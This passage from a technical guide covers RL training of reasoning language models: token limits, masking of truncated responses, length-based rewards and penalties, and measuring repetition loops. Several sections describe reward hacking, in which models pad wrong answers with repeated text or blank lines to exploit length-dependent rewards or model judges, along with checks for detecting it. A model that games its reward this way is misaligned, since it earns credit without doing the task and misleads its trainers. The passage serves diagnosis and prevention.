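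Yeo and colleagues found that the truncation rate levelled off below 100%, and took this as a sign that the limit had begun to shorten responses. The limit takes effect late because it changes the reward only for responses that would exceed it. A response that needed 14,400 tokens to be correct can lose its whole reward when a correct one of 14,300 tokens loses none, so the limit has almost no effect on a model whose responses average 5,000 tokens. Under GRPO, the limit also shortens responses only when the group contains a correct one, so a group in which every response is truncated does nothing to shorten later responses.

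A limit also cuts off more wrong responses than right ones. Chen, Min and colleagues (2025) measured the length of both for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B in *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models*. On 500 MATH test problems, the model's correct responses averaged 3,792 tokens and its wrong ones 10,485. On AIME 2024, the averages were 6,987 and 13,401. A limit of 8,000 tokens would therefore cut off few correct responses on MATH and mostly affect wrong ones, but on AIME it would probably cut off many correct ones too.

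### Why mean length is not enough

Truncation distorts mean response length, the most common length statistic. Suppose that at first every response finishes, and the mean is 1,000 tokens. Later, 20% of responses loop until they reach a limit of 4,096 tokens, while the other 80% still average 1,000. The overall mean is now 0.8 × 1,000 + 0.2 × 4,096, or about 1,620 tokens. This is a 62% increase, although the average length of finished responses hasn't changed.

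In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tracked the truncation rate separately from the mean length of finished responses. (They call the truncation rate the "clip ratio", which is unrelated to PPO's cap on probability changes.) They trained ten base models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters with GRPO and a correctness reward. For most of the models, the token limit cut off fewer than 5% of responses while the finished ones grew steadily longer, which is consistent with real growth in reasoning.

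Mistral-7B was the exception. Its truncation rate was high, the length of its finished responses varied widely, and when the researchers read its responses they found incoherent text in a mixture of languages. The two usual curves would not have revealed this, because mean length rose, as it did for the models without these problems, and accuracy on GSM8K rose from 21.2% to 75.0%.

The average length of finished responses can also mislead on its own, because it leaves out responses that hit the token limit. As more long responses hit the limit, this average can level off or fall even while the model is writing more. A flat average is reassuring only if the truncation rate is also flat.

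### Choosing the limit

Raising the token limit can make results worse. Yeo and colleagues compared windows of about 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens on Llama-3.1-8B, using the same number of training samples for each. The prompt took up to 2,048 tokens, so responses were limited to 2,048, 6,144 and 14,336 tokens. The 8,000-token window did better than both the smaller and the larger one. Yeo and colleagues infer that a model needs more training to learn to use a larger window. All three runs used a reward that depended on length, so the ranking may not hold for a reward based only on correctness.

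Chen and colleagues raised the limit during training instead. Their base model, Qwen2.5-32B, tended to ramble or repeat itself early on, and an initial limit of 8,000 tokens cut these responses short. Useful responses were around 500 tokens long at first, so the limit left them room to grow, and they later extended it to 20,000. The same schedule makes more sense for a small base model than for a distilled model, which already writes thousands of tokens before training begins.

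A reasonable first limit lets nearly all of the starting model's correct responses finish. Finding it requires measuring response lengths on the actual training questions under a generous limit. With TRL's default limit of 256 tokens, the distilled model above would have almost nothing to learn from, because its correct answers average 3,792 tokens.

### What to do with responses that hit the limit

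The simplest choice is to score a cut-off response as wrong. The main objection, made in *DAPO* (2025), is that this penalises sound reasoning just for being long, which adds noise to the reward. *DAPO* first tries masking, which it calls overlong filtering and which excludes the tokens of a cut-off response from the loss. Masking raised the AIME 2024 score of Qwen2.5-32B from 30% to 36% in training.

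They then added a graded penalty, which begins some distance before the limit. With *L* for the length of the response, the penalty is

$$R_{\text{length}}=\begin{cases}0 & L\le L_{\max}-L_{\text{buffer}}\\[2pt]\dfrac{(L_{\max}-L_{\text{buffer}})-L}{L_{\text{buffer}}} & L_{\max}-L_{\text{buffer}}<L\le L_{\max}\\[6pt]-1 & L>L_{\max}\end{cases}$$

With a limit of 4,096 tokens and a buffer of 1,024, the penalty starts at 3,072 tokens. A response of 3,584 tokens is halfway through the buffer, so it gets (3,072 − 3,584)/1,024 = −0.5. DAPO used a limit of 20,480 and a buffer of 4,096. A change to the cap on probability increases had brought the score to 38%, and adding the penalty raised it to 41%. Each change was added on top of the earlier ones, so the gain from each might have been different in another order.

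The length penalty has to be small enough that a long correct response still scores higher than a short wrong one. DAPO gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and its penalty reaches 1 point at the token limit. A correct response that ends at the limit therefore scores 0, one point more than a short wrong one. If a trainer uses the same penalty with rewards of 1 and 0, both responses score 0. Halving the penalty would put the correct response half a point ahead.

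GRPO's division by the standard deviation creates a second problem. Suppose all four responses to a question are wrong and only one, at 3,100 tokens, is long enough to enter the buffer. Its penalty is 0.027, but dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the scale, so its advantage is −1.73 and each of the three shorter wrong answers gets +0.58. The group therefore produces a full-sized update that only trains the model to give wrong answers in fewer tokens. DAPO avoids this because its filter drops all-wrong groups whatever their penalties. Using the penalty without that filter is risky with a small model, which often gets every response in a group wrong.

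### Conflicting evidence on masking

Later studies disagree about whether masking helps and how it affects length. Liu, Liu et al. (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, trained a base and an instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-8B on mathematics, with limits between 8,000 and 20,000 tokens. He et al. trained Qwen2.5-3B on the Countdown puzzle with the other parts of DAPO in place, and compared using masking, the graded penalty, or neither.

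| Study | Limit | Accuracy with masking | Length with masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Liu and colleagues | 8,000 | Clearly better | Shorter than without |
| Liu, Liu and colleagues | 20,000 | Little different | Longer than without |
| He and colleagues | 3,072 | No gain | Longest of the variants |

The contents of the cut-off responses explain part of this. With a 20,000-token limit, Liu, Liu and colleagues found that many of these responses were repetitive or had no prospect of ending. With an 8,000-token limit, more were ordinary reasoning that had run out of room, so scoring them as wrong did more harm and masking them helped more. On Countdown, long responses are seldom useful, and masking the cut-off ones removes the only pressure against length. This is also how He and colleagues explain the growth they saw.

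It's harder to explain why masking made responses shorter at the 8,000-token limit. Masking removes a penalty on long responses, so its direct effect should be to lengthen them. Liu, Liu and colleagues write that the mask encourages concise answers, but they don't explain how.

The effect of masking cut-off responses may depend on whether the code still counts them toward the group's average reward. Suppose two responses in a group of four are correct and two hit the token limit. If the code counts all four, the average is 0.5 and each correct response gets an advantage of +1, so the update favours responses that finish. If the code removes the cut-off responses before computing the average, both remaining rewards are 1 and the group provides no training signal. Both methods are called masking, so it is worth checking which one the code uses.

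Masking may also help a model learn to stop. In the instruction-tuned model, the proportion of cut-off responses that were stuck in repetition rose during training without masking but stayed low with it. Because this proportion covers only cut-off responses, it doesn't show whether masking made repetitive cut-off responses rarer overall.

The graded penalty did no better on Countdown. It produced the shortest responses, and He and colleagues think it limited exploration. They used a buffer of 2,048 tokens, so with a limit of 3,072 the penalty would have begun after 1,024 tokens. DAPO's own settings applied no penalty over the first 80% of the limit. The result is therefore better evidence about wide buffers than about graded penalties in general.

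To decide whether to mask cut-off responses, I would let a sample of them continue to twice the limit. If a fair number reach the right answer, the limit is too low, and raising it is better than masking if the budget allows. If nearly all keep looping, a reward of 0 is accurate and there is little reason to exclude them from the update.

### A reward that pays for length

Some trainers put length into the reward on purpose. Yeo and colleagues did so to stop the collapse they had seen with the correctness reward. They wanted a correct answer to score more when it was short, and a wrong answer to score more when it was long, on the theory that a model that is failing should think for longer. A cosine curve joins the two ends smoothly:

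$$R(L)=r_{L}+\tfrac{1}{2}\,(r_0-r_{L})\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi L}{L_{\max}}\right)$$

Here *r*₀ is the reward at zero length and *r*_L the reward as the length approaches the limit. (The version printed in the paper's appendix runs the other way if the two values go in as listed, so anyone copying it should check both ends.) For correct answers, the reward fell from +2 to +1. For wrong answers, it rose from −10 to 0. Any response that reached the limit of 14,336 tokens got −10. These settings give the following rewards:

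| Tokens | Wrong answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | −9.53 | +1.95 |
| 4,000 | −8.20 | +1.82 |
| 8,000 | −4.09 | +1.41 |
| 12,000 | −0.64 | +1.06 |
| 14,336 | −10 | −10 |

A model that lengthens a wrong answer from 2,000 to 12,000 tokens gains 8.9 points without getting any closer to the solution. Answering correctly in 2,000 tokens would have gained it 11.5 points, so the gain from padding is 77% of the gain from solving the problem.

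The effect of length on the expected reward depends on *p*, the model's chance of answering correctly. Extra length raises the reward for a wrong answer ten times as much as it lowers the reward for a correct one. Padding that leaves *p* unchanged therefore raises the expected reward whenever 10(1 − *p*) is greater than *p*, or when *p* is below about 91%. That includes almost any question worth training on, so longer responses earn more on average, at least until they get close to the limit.

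At first, Llama-3.1-8B's response length and training accuracy were much steadier under this reward than under the correctness reward, and its benchmark scores improved. But with more training, the model began to lengthen its responses to hard questions by repeating itself. It also used the word "alternatively" less often, which Yeo and colleagues had counted as a rough sign that the model was trying another approach. They noticed that the push toward length and the repetition were both stronger when training accuracy was low, as expected from the 91% threshold.

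Other settings failed faster. In one, the reward for a correct answer rose with length from 0 to 10, while wrong answers always got 0. Response length rose sharply, and the model became less able to finish within the window. Lowering the reward for correct answers relative to wrong ones also produced longer responses. The researchers compare this to risk aversion, since the model then needs more confidence before an answer is worth giving.

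### What the repetition penalty changed

To discourage the copying, Yeo and colleagues subtracted 0.05 from the reward at every token of any 40-token sequence that had already appeared in the response. Traces became shorter and benchmark scores improved. The penalty worked best when applied to the repeated tokens themselves, presumably because the training signal then identified which part of the response was at fault. PPO can penalise individual tokens this way, but standard GRPO computes a single advantage per response and would spread the penalty over the whole text.

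The researchers also discounted the penalty by 1% for each token of distance, so that it acted mainly on the text just before the repetition. The penalties on any one token can therefore total at most 0.05/0.01 = 5 points, while padding a wrong answer can gain 8.9. The repetition penalty thus makes copied text less rewarding than new text, but adding new text that contributes nothing can still increase the reward.

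Discounting the correctness reward in the same way lowered accuracy. The model started at 50.4% on MATH-500 and reached 57.8% with a discount on the repetition penalty alone. With a 1% discount on both, it dropped to 47.9%. It also wrote "alternatively" more often, because it abandoned any approach that didn't work quickly. The word's count therefore fell when the model was padding and rose when it was giving up too early, so it's a poor measure of reasoning quality.

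Combining the cosine reward with the repetition penalty did prevent collapse in one case. After imitation training on long traces, Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed when rewarded only for correctness. With the combined reward, its average over four benchmarks rose from 47.3% to 49.7%.

### Other attempts to encourage length

Chen and colleagues tested a more direct reward, *L*/*L*_max plus 1 for a correct answer or minus 1 for a wrong one. A correct answer always scores higher than a wrong one, because the length term never exceeds 1 and correctness makes a difference of 2. But when every answer in a group is wrong, their rewards differ only by length, so longer answers score higher.

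They compared this reward with four other interventions:

- training only on questions whose correct responses were longer on average than the wrong ones;
- training on the longest correct and the shortest wrong response to a question, if the correct one was longer;
- a reward for words such as "wait" and "verify", which stopped rising after 20 of them;
- masking cut-off responses.

All five methods made responses longer. The direct length reward had the largest effect and masking one of the smallest. Accuracy fell in every case except the reward for reasoning words. As responses lengthened, fewer of them finished, so at least part of the lost accuracy came from truncation rather than worse reasoning. Chen and colleagues conclude that length is a result of better reasoning, not a cause of it. Their experiments support the narrower claim that forcing responses to be longer doesn't improve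 reasoning. They don't rule out that a model needs room to write before it can improve.

A length reward can also cause problems when the target is only a few hundred tokens. In *Chart-RVR*, Sinha, Frunza and colleagues (2025) trained models of 3 to 4 billion parameters to answer questions about charts. The reward included 1 point for a response of 150 to 400 tokens, the same as for a correct answer. Small models of this kind often write little reasoning before training, and some padded their responses with blank lines or repeated steps. The researchers report that this usually happened early in training and could lead to a collapse from which the model never recovered.

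They fixed it by giving partial credit for length. A response of 100 tokens earned half a point and one of more than 150 earned the full point, but more than five line breaks in a row reduced the length reward to zero. The line-break check blocks only one kind of filler. A model that repeats a full sentence would still pass, so this project relied on other parts of the reward, which compared the reasoning with reference solutions, to discourage repetition.

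### Penalties on length

Trainers more often want shorter responses, because long ones cost more to generate. A fixed penalty per token is awkward, since 2,000 tokens may be wasteful for one question and barely enough for another. Group-relative penalties avoid this by comparing each response with others to the same question. In a 2026 experiment on Qwen3-4B, researchers used GRPO with the reward

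$$R=\text{correct}\times\bigl(1-\alpha\,\sigma(z)\bigr),\qquad z=\frac{L-\text{mean}}{\text{std}}$$

where *correct* is 1 or 0, the mean and standard deviation cover only the correct responses in the group, and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Take α = 0.4 and three correct responses of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens. Their rewards are 0.91, 0.80 and 0.69. A wrong response gets 0 at any length, so neither padding it nor cutting it short gains anything.

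This design is much safer than the cosine reward, but its penalty keeps favouring the shortest correct response even when there is nothing left to trim. Because *z* has no units, three correct responses of 299, 300 and 301 tokens would also get 0.91, 0.80 and 0.69. He and colleagues mention an alternative, ShortRL, which neither rewards nor penalises lengths within a moderate range.

Dividing advantages by the standard deviation would make matters worse. When every response in a group is correct, rewards differ only because of length, and the division would scale those differences up to full strength however small α was. The Qwen3-4B experiment did not use this division.

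Accuracy on AIME 2025 held up in their runs, but the test was noisy because they sampled only one response per problem at each checkpoint. Training had a side effect on a different task, in which the model had to count the spelling errors in a text of about 2,500 tokens that contained one misspelled word. The original model checked word by word and was right in 94% of 100 attempts. After 100 training steps with α = 0.4, accuracy was 84%. In half of the failures, the model had checked paragraph by paragraph and found no errors. Prompting it to work step by step restored word-by-word checking.

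The drop is about 2.3 standard errors on a single text, so its exact size means little, but it illustrates a risk that a mathematics benchmark would miss. The training had taught the model to choose a lower-effort strategy at the outset, even on a task that called for thoroughness. Anyone who trains with a length penalty should include a few such tasks in the evaluation.

A length penalty also doesn't suit a model that hasn't yet learned to reason at length, such as Qwen3-1.7B-Base in Nohara and colleagues' study. A distilled model that already writes too much may not need one, since Fatemi and colleagues' second phase of PPO shortened responses without a length term.

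### When a model is the verifier

When a model acts as the judge, it may give higher scores to longer derivations, so the reward can depend on length even if its formula has no length term. A rule that compares two numbers avoids this because its score doesn't depend on the length of the response.

Suppose a judge accepts 5% of short wrong answers and 15% of long ones. On a question that the model gets right 20% of the time, padding raises the expected reward by 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.08. This gain is small, but training can reinforce padding on every question. A judge that accepts some very short outputs regardless of content would shorten responses instead. In runs with model judges, responses grew from about 2,000 to 4,900 tokens in one case and shrank to a single token in another.

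One precaution is to limit the judge's input. Yeo and colleagues gave their judge, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the reference solution and only the last 20 lines of the response. They did this to avoid confusing the judge, but it also hides the length of the trace.

Avoiding the need for a judge may be better still. When the researchers trained models on a large set of questions from the web, many without short answers, the model trained with the judge scored 40.4% on a 1,000-question sample of MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, compared with 35.1% for the one trained with a rule. When they kept only questions with short answers, both methods scored 41.4%, and the rule was slightly ahead on two of the other three benchmarks. A trainer can score a fixed set of short-answer questions by rule throughout the run if a judge is unavoidable. If the judge's scores rise with length but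 the rule's scores don't, the judge is probably responding to length.

### Is growth under a correctness reward "hacking"?

Researchers do not use the term length hacking consistently. Yeo and colleagues use it for the repetition under the cosine reward, but call the earlier growth in length under the correctness reward a stability problem. Zeng and colleagues call Mistral's growth unhealthy. Chen and colleagues use "reward hacking" for all their attempts to encourage length, although masking and selecting questions do not change the reward formula.

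There is a case for using the term broadly. When the loss divides by response length, a model that drifts toward long wrong answers is exploiting a flaw in its objective, which is what people usually mean by hacking. The result also looks the same to a reader, who sees longer responses but no better answers.

However, "hacking" normally implies that the reward goes up. The reward went down in the first runs by Yeo and colleagues, and it never changed on Fatemi and colleagues' unsolvable problems. Responses can also grow longer for legitimate reasons under a correctness reward. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B without a length reward, its AIME 2024 accuracy rose from 2% to 37% as its responses lengthened. The term "hacking" isn't very useful if it covers both this growth and a model printing blank lines.

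The narrow definition is more practical because it identifies what to fix. Under this definition, length hacking requires a reward that depends on length, either directly, as with the cosine reward, or through a judge, so the way to stop it is to change the reward. If the reward doesn't depend on length, changing it won't help, and the trainer should look at the loss, the token limit and the difficulty of the questions. Selecting questions by the length of their correct responses is a borderline case. The verifier's score doesn't depend on length, but longer responses score higher in the selected data, so length has become a surface cue.

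A trainer can check which situation applies without further training. The trainer takes wrong responses that finished well within the limit, inserts a few hundred tokens of irrelevant text before the final answer, and scores them again with the full reward, including any judge. If the average score rises, the reward itself favours padding.

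## Measuring repetition and loops

A response that has grown from 1,000 tokens to 4,000 may contain more reasoning, or the same reasoning followed by one sentence repeated up to the token limit. Counting repeated text helps to separate the two cases. The usual unit is the n-gram, a run of *n* consecutive tokens. The repetition rate is the share of a response's n-grams that have already occurred in it:

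$$\text{repetition rate}=1-\frac{\text{distinct n-grams}}{\text{all n-grams}}$$

Suppose a model writes the same sentence five times in a row, and the sentence has 12 tokens, all different. The 60 tokens contain 57 four-grams but only 12 distinct ones, because a four-gram can start at only 12 different places in the sentence. The rate is 1 − 12/57, or about 0.79.

The rate includes ordinary phrases when *n* is small and only verbatim copying when *n* is large. *Crosslingual On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multilingual Reasoning* (2026) uses values from 2 to 6 to cover both short phrases and longer fragments. The rate also rises with length in healthy text because common phrases recur, so comparing a 4,000-token response directly with a 1,000-token one is misleading.

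A trainer can check a run in four steps:

1. Separate the responses that finished from those that hit the token limit.
2. Compute the four-gram rate in successive stretches of 500 tokens. New reasoning keeps it fairly steady, while a loop makes it jump. If the 12-token sentence fills a whole stretch, the rate is 0.98.
3. Count the responses that meet a strict definition of a loop.
4. Read a sample of the flagged responses and the longest unflagged ones.

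In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) count a response as looping if it contains the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times. When they loosened this to a 10-token sequence occurring 10 times, the looping rate of QwQ-32B rose from 4% to 49%. They read responses that only the looser rule had flagged, and nearly all were false alarms, such as harmless reuse of an algebraic expression.

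The rule has to suit the token limit. Text that repeats every *L* tokens must run for 19*L* + 30 tokens before a 30-token sequence has occurred 20 times. That is 258 tokens for the 12-token sentence and 1,930 for a 100-token paragraph. Under a limit of 1,024 tokens, the rule can't detect any loop with a period above 52 tokens. Pipis and colleagues allowed reasoning models 30,000 tokens and halved the required count for models that write less. The rule in Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* is a better starting point for short limits. It requires at least four repeats covering at least 60 characters.

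### Penalising the repeated tokens

The repetition penalty that Yeo and colleagues added to their length reward also works by counting n-grams. The algorithm starts with an empty set of n-grams and a penalty of zero for every token, then moves through the response one position at a time:

1. Take the 40 tokens that start at the current position.
2. If the set already contains this sequence, set the penalty of each of its 40 tokens to −0.05.
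3. Add the sequence to the set and move to the next position.

Step 2 sets the penalty instead of adding to it, so overlapping repeats never penalize a token twice. In the 60-token example, the first repeated sequence starts at token 13, after the first copy of the sentence, so tokens 13 to 60 each get −0.05, a total of −2.4. Four copies would get no penalty, because they end at token 48 and the first repeated 40-token sequence ends at token 52.

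Charging only the repeated tokens spares the sound work before a loop, provided that the penalty also fades with distance. Each kind of reward therefore has its own discount factor in PPO's advantage:

$$\hat{A}_t=\sum_{l}\sum_{m}\gamma_m^{\,l}\,r_{m,t+l}-V(s_t)$$

Here *m* ranges over the kinds of reward, *r* is the reward at a token, γ is the discount per token of distance, and *V* is the value network's prediction. Without a discount, a 5,000-token loop would subtract 250 points from the return of every earlier token, while a correct answer earns at most 2. With γ = 0.99, a token 500 places before the loop loses only about 0.03.

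The model scored better with a milder discount. With γ = 0.999 for repetition and no discount for correctness, it reached 58.0% on MATH-500, compared with 55.7% with no discount at all, and had the best scores on two of the other three benchmarks. With γ = 0.99, it did worse than with no discount on all three of those.

### What n-gram counts miss and wrongly flag

A loop can go undetected if one number changes with each repetition. If the 12-token sentence contains a number that goes up by one in each copy, the number of distinct four-grams rises from 12 to 28, and the rate falls from 0.79 to 0.51. Every 30- or 40-token sequence contains a new combination of numbers, so neither the strict loop rule nor the training penalty detects the loop, however long it runs.

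Replacing every number with a placeholder before counting brings the repetition rate back to 0.79. But it also raises the rate for a table or a check of 20 cases, even though each line adds something new. The reader then has to judge whether the list of cases ends and whether the question calls for it. Long decimals cause a similar problem because some correct expansions repeat the same digits forever.

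Paraphrased loops are harder to count. Pipis and colleagues describe a response by OpenThinker3-1.5B to a problem about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. The model made a mistake about the digit sums, reached a contradiction and started again. It then repeated the mistake several times in different words.

A model can also keep reasoning after it has found the answer. If it reaches 105 and then confirms it by five new methods, the trace has a low repetition rate. To detect this, the trainer has to locate the first appearance of the final answer and count the tokens after it. The same check helps explain some verbatim loops. Phi-4-reasoning often found the answer and then wrote "We'll produce answer in plain text" and similar sentences without end. It looped more on easy problems than on hard ones, probably because it reached the answer more often on the easy ones.

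### Compression, keywords and model judges

A file compressor replaces text that has already occurred with a short reference, so repetitive text shrinks more. The compression ratio (compressed size divided by original size) falls when a response loops, and the trainer doesn't have to choose a value of *n*. Tables also lower the ratio. *LoopGuard* (2026) reduces these false alarms by flagging a response only if it has a low compression ratio, a low share of distinct tokens and a length close to the limit. This works for loops that never end, but it misses a response that loops for 1,000 tokens and then recovers.

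Counts of words such as "wait" are easy to compute, but they measure style more than repetition. Liquid AI recorded the token that began each loop in an early version of its 2.6-billion-parameter model. "Wait" began 2.6% of the loops, while "the" began 11.4%. A high count can also come from useful checking, so keyword counts are better for choosing which responses to read than for deciding which ones loop.

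A model judge can detect paraphrased loops, which none of the other measures can do reliably. It costs more to run, and its errors depend on the prompt, so its labels need checking against a hand-labelled sample. Using the same judge for every checkpoint is as important as using the same n-gram rule.

### Small models trained on long traces

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners*, used GPT-4o-mini to judge responses to MATH-500. They compared models fine-tuned on traces from Gemini with models fine-tuned on much longer traces from DeepSeek-R1. Smaller models and models trained on the longer traces repeated themselves more. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on long DeepSeek traces, over 60% of the wrong answers were due to repetition. One response contains "wait" 577 times, repeats a single paragraph 180 times, and never gives a final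 answer.

The 60% is a share of wrong answers, so for a model that is wrong on 20% of questions, it corresponds to 12% of all responses. It also doesn't show that the model would have been right without the loop, because a model may loop when it can't work out how to continue. However, at the end of 87.5% of repeated blocks, the token that ends the response was among the five most likely, so these models were often fairly close to stopping.

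Fine-tuning a small model on a small set of long traces can lower its accuracy, and training on many more may not fully restore it. In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned nine models on between 8,000 and 220,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1. After 8,000 to 16,000 traces, Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote much longer responses and got fewer answers right. Even after 220,000, its average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks was 11%, down from 14% before fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-14B also lost accuracy at first, from 50% to 45%, but was well above its starting level after 16,000 traces.

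Luo and colleagues think that small models copy the style of long reasoning before they learn its substance. After training on only 8,000 traces, the share of Qwen responses containing reflection, such as a decision to check again, rose from below 5% to about 75%. A response counted as reflective only if it passed both a keyword test and a judgment by GPT-4o-mini. Reflective responses from the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models were about 2,000 tokens longer than non-reflective ones.

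The researchers also tested arithmetic expressions with 5 to 15 operations, which require no choice of strategy. After training on 8,000 traces, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell by 30%, while its responses grew from about 600 tokens to 3,600. The researchers conclude that longer responses leave more room for errors to accumulate. Noisier updates may also have caused some of the harm, because the 8,000-trace runs used batches of 8 examples while the largest runs used batches of 128, all at the same learning rate.

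### Why models loop

Small fine-tuned models loop far more often than the models they imitate. Pipis and colleagues measured this on AIME problems with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in 4%. Among the Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the rate was 76% at 1.5 billion parameters and 37% at 32 billion. A student that had copied its teacher exactly would loop just as rarely, so the gap between student and teacher suggests errors in what the student learned.

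The researchers propose two mechanisms, which they tested by training small models to find a path through a star-shaped graph. They call one risk aversion. Suppose the teacher takes the correct next step 70% of the time and goes back to the start 30% of the time. If the student can't tell the correct step from four others, the best fit to the training data gives each of the five a probability of 0.7/5 = 0.14. Going back is easy to learn and keeps its probability of 0.3, so it is the most probable choice and greedy decoding always takes it. In the experiment, greedy accuracy was 5.5%, below the 20% expected from guessing. Looping nearly disappeared when shorter paths made the correct step easier to learn.

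The other mechanism, correlated errors, can cause loops even when no step is difficult. The teacher chooses evenly among five branches, but the student gives one branch slightly too much probability and tends to favour the same branch each time it returns to that point. Greedy decoding turns this small preference into a repeated choice. Accuracy was 44% with greedy decoding and about 99% with some randomness. Training on walks that favoured untried branches eliminated the loops under greedy decoding.

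Real models are harder to analyse, but one example is consistent with risk aversion. The researchers cut off a response by the student, OpenThinker3-1.5B, just before its final loop, then had both the student and its teacher continue from there 50 times, with some randomness. GPT-5 judged that 34 of the teacher's continuations contained a key insight into the problem, compared with one of the student's.

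Once a loop starts, each copy makes the next one more likely. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) examines this under top-p sampling, which discards the least likely tokens before choosing one. A loop locks when the repeated token is the only one left at every position. Half of the tested sentences had locked after 5 repetitions in one model and 71 in another, with the other models in between. Loops that have not locked can also last until the length limit. A loop with a 0.01% chance of escape at each token has a 74% chance of lasting another 3,000 tokens.

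### Why higher temperature hides the fault

Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token, and zero means greedy decoding. A higher temperature gives the model more chances to leave a loop before it becomes locked in, but it doesn't correct what the model has learned. In the graph task with a difficult step and some exploration in the training walks, the model at temperature 1 needed 67 steps on average, compared with 25 for a perfect learner. OpenThinker3's loops largely disappeared at higher temperatures, but its responses remained much longer than its teacher's. Raising the temperature worked well only for the correlated errors, where the model's paths were about as long as the teacher's.

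In a loop-removal experiment, Liquid AI trained Qwen3.5-4B to prefer other tokens at the position where each loop first began to repeat. Looping fell from 22.9% to 1% under greedy decoding, and the model's scores on ordinary benchmarks rose. The training examples taught no new mathematics, so loops had probably been preventing the model from reaching answers it could already find. After training, it scored best at low temperatures. Higher temperatures had helped before mainly because they reduced looping.

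Training logs can understate how often a model loops. Luo and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 during reinforcement learning and at 0.6 in evaluation, a common arrangement. A model may rarely loop in its training samples but still loop often for users who run it at a lower temperature.

### Two kinds of loop and an early warning

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) distinguish numerical loops, which repeat digits, from statement loops, which repeat sentences. They count repeated digits as a loop only when the repetition runs past 500 tokens, because none of their problems requires more than 500 digits. Their 700 test problems include long square roots and logic puzzles chosen to provoke looping.

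Numerical loops were common in every kind of open model. Statement loops occurred in at most 3% of responses from base and instruction-tuned models, but in 4% to 45% of responses from reasoning models. This fits the view that models learn statement loops from training on reasoning traces.

Duan and colleagues report no significant link between looping and either model size or distillation, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. But among their Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the total looping rate fell from 62% at 7 billion parameters to 56% at 14 billion and 50% at 32 billion. The Qwen3 models showed no such trend, and one distilled 8-billion-parameter model looped in only 15% of responses. Size seems to matter among models trained on the same traces, but differences in training can outweigh it across families. The study included no model below 7 billion parameters and used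 a mild repetition penalty for its open models, so its rates aren't directly comparable with those of Pipis and colleagues.

Before the text of a statement loop repeats, the model often returns to the same ideas in new words. Duan and colleagues detect this from the model's hidden states, the internal numbers from which it computes the next token. A linear classifier gives each sentence *i* a score *x*, which is higher when the hidden states resemble those of a loop. The detector then keeps a running total:

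$$S_i=\max\bigl(0,\;S_{i-1}+x_i-r\bigr)$$

The reference value *r* is the average score in normal responses, so ordinary fluctuations tend to cancel out. An alarm goes off when the total stays above a threshold for several sentences in a row.

Across eight models, the detector caught 64% to 76% of statement loops before the text repeated, on average 37 to 51 sentences ahead. It raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal responses. If 10% of responses loop, about a quarter of the alarms from a detector with 74% detection and 24% false alarms are correct. That is good enough for choosing traces to read, but stopping generation at every alarm would cut off many normal responses.

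### Comparing a run with its own starting point

Much looping is already there when reinforcement learning begins. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking*, a January 2026 release note for a 1.2-billion-parameter model, gives the loop rate after each stage of training:

| Stage | Responses with loops |
|---|---|
| Mid-training, which included reasoning traces | 15.74% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 14.98% |
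| Preference training, with looping responses as bad examples | 4.32% |
| Reinforcement learning, with an n-gram penalty early on | 0.36% |

The last stage also masked overlong responses, so the penalty may not explain all of the final drop. Without such measures, reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily reduce looping. Phi-4-reasoning looped in 43% of responses under greedy decoding, and the version with a little additional reinforcement learning looped in 45%. *Jais 3* (2026) uses Liquid AI's method to treat loops before reinforcement learning starts in all six of its models, which range from 0.9 to 375 billion parameters.

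A trainer therefore has to compare the final model with the checkpoint from which reinforcement learning began. Comparing it with an earlier version can wrongly suggest that reinforcement learning lengthened the responses. When Luo and colleagues started reinforcement learning from a model fine-tuned on 8,000 long traces, its responses remained longer and less accurate than those of a model not trained on them. But reinforcement learning quickly shortened the responses of models trained on long traces, so the excess length came from the fine-tuning.

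Both checkpoints should answer the same questions at the same temperature, ideally once with greedy decoding and once at the temperature planned for use. Any repetition penalty should be off, since it can hide loops. The token limit must also match. If a response contains 1,000 tokens of reasoning and then loops until it reaches the token limit, about half of it is repetition at a limit of 2,000 tokens and 90% at a limit of 10,000.

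Loops should also be counted as a share of all responses, not only of the cut-off ones as in the masking experiments on Qwen3-8B.

If a loop rule combines several signs, the trainer should record each sign separately, because the combined rate can fall while one sign rises. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) flags a response for more than 20 self-correction phrases, repeated step headings or many duplicate paragraphs. On AIME 2025, the share of Qwen3-8B's responses that the rule flagged fell from 56.8% before reinforcement learning to 48.1% after training with a baseline reward, while self-correction phrases rose from 0.9 to 25.4 per response. Before training, flagged responses were right more often than the others (25.9% against 16.1%), but after training they were right less often (24.2% against 53.4%).

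## Checking for missing, empty and unreadable reasoning

An empty trace repeats nothing and never hits the token limit, so it passes the checks for length and loops. Finding it takes a parser, a short program that splits each response into reasoning trace and final answer and records whatever is missing or out of place. It can work in five steps:

1. Set aside responses that hit the token limit, where a missing closing tag only means that the model ran out of room.
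2. Count the tags. Each should appear exactly once.
3. Check their order. The trace should open and close before the answer begins.
4. Strip the spaces and line breaks from the text between the tags and count the remaining words.
5. Count the final answers. There should be one, with no reasoning mixed into it.

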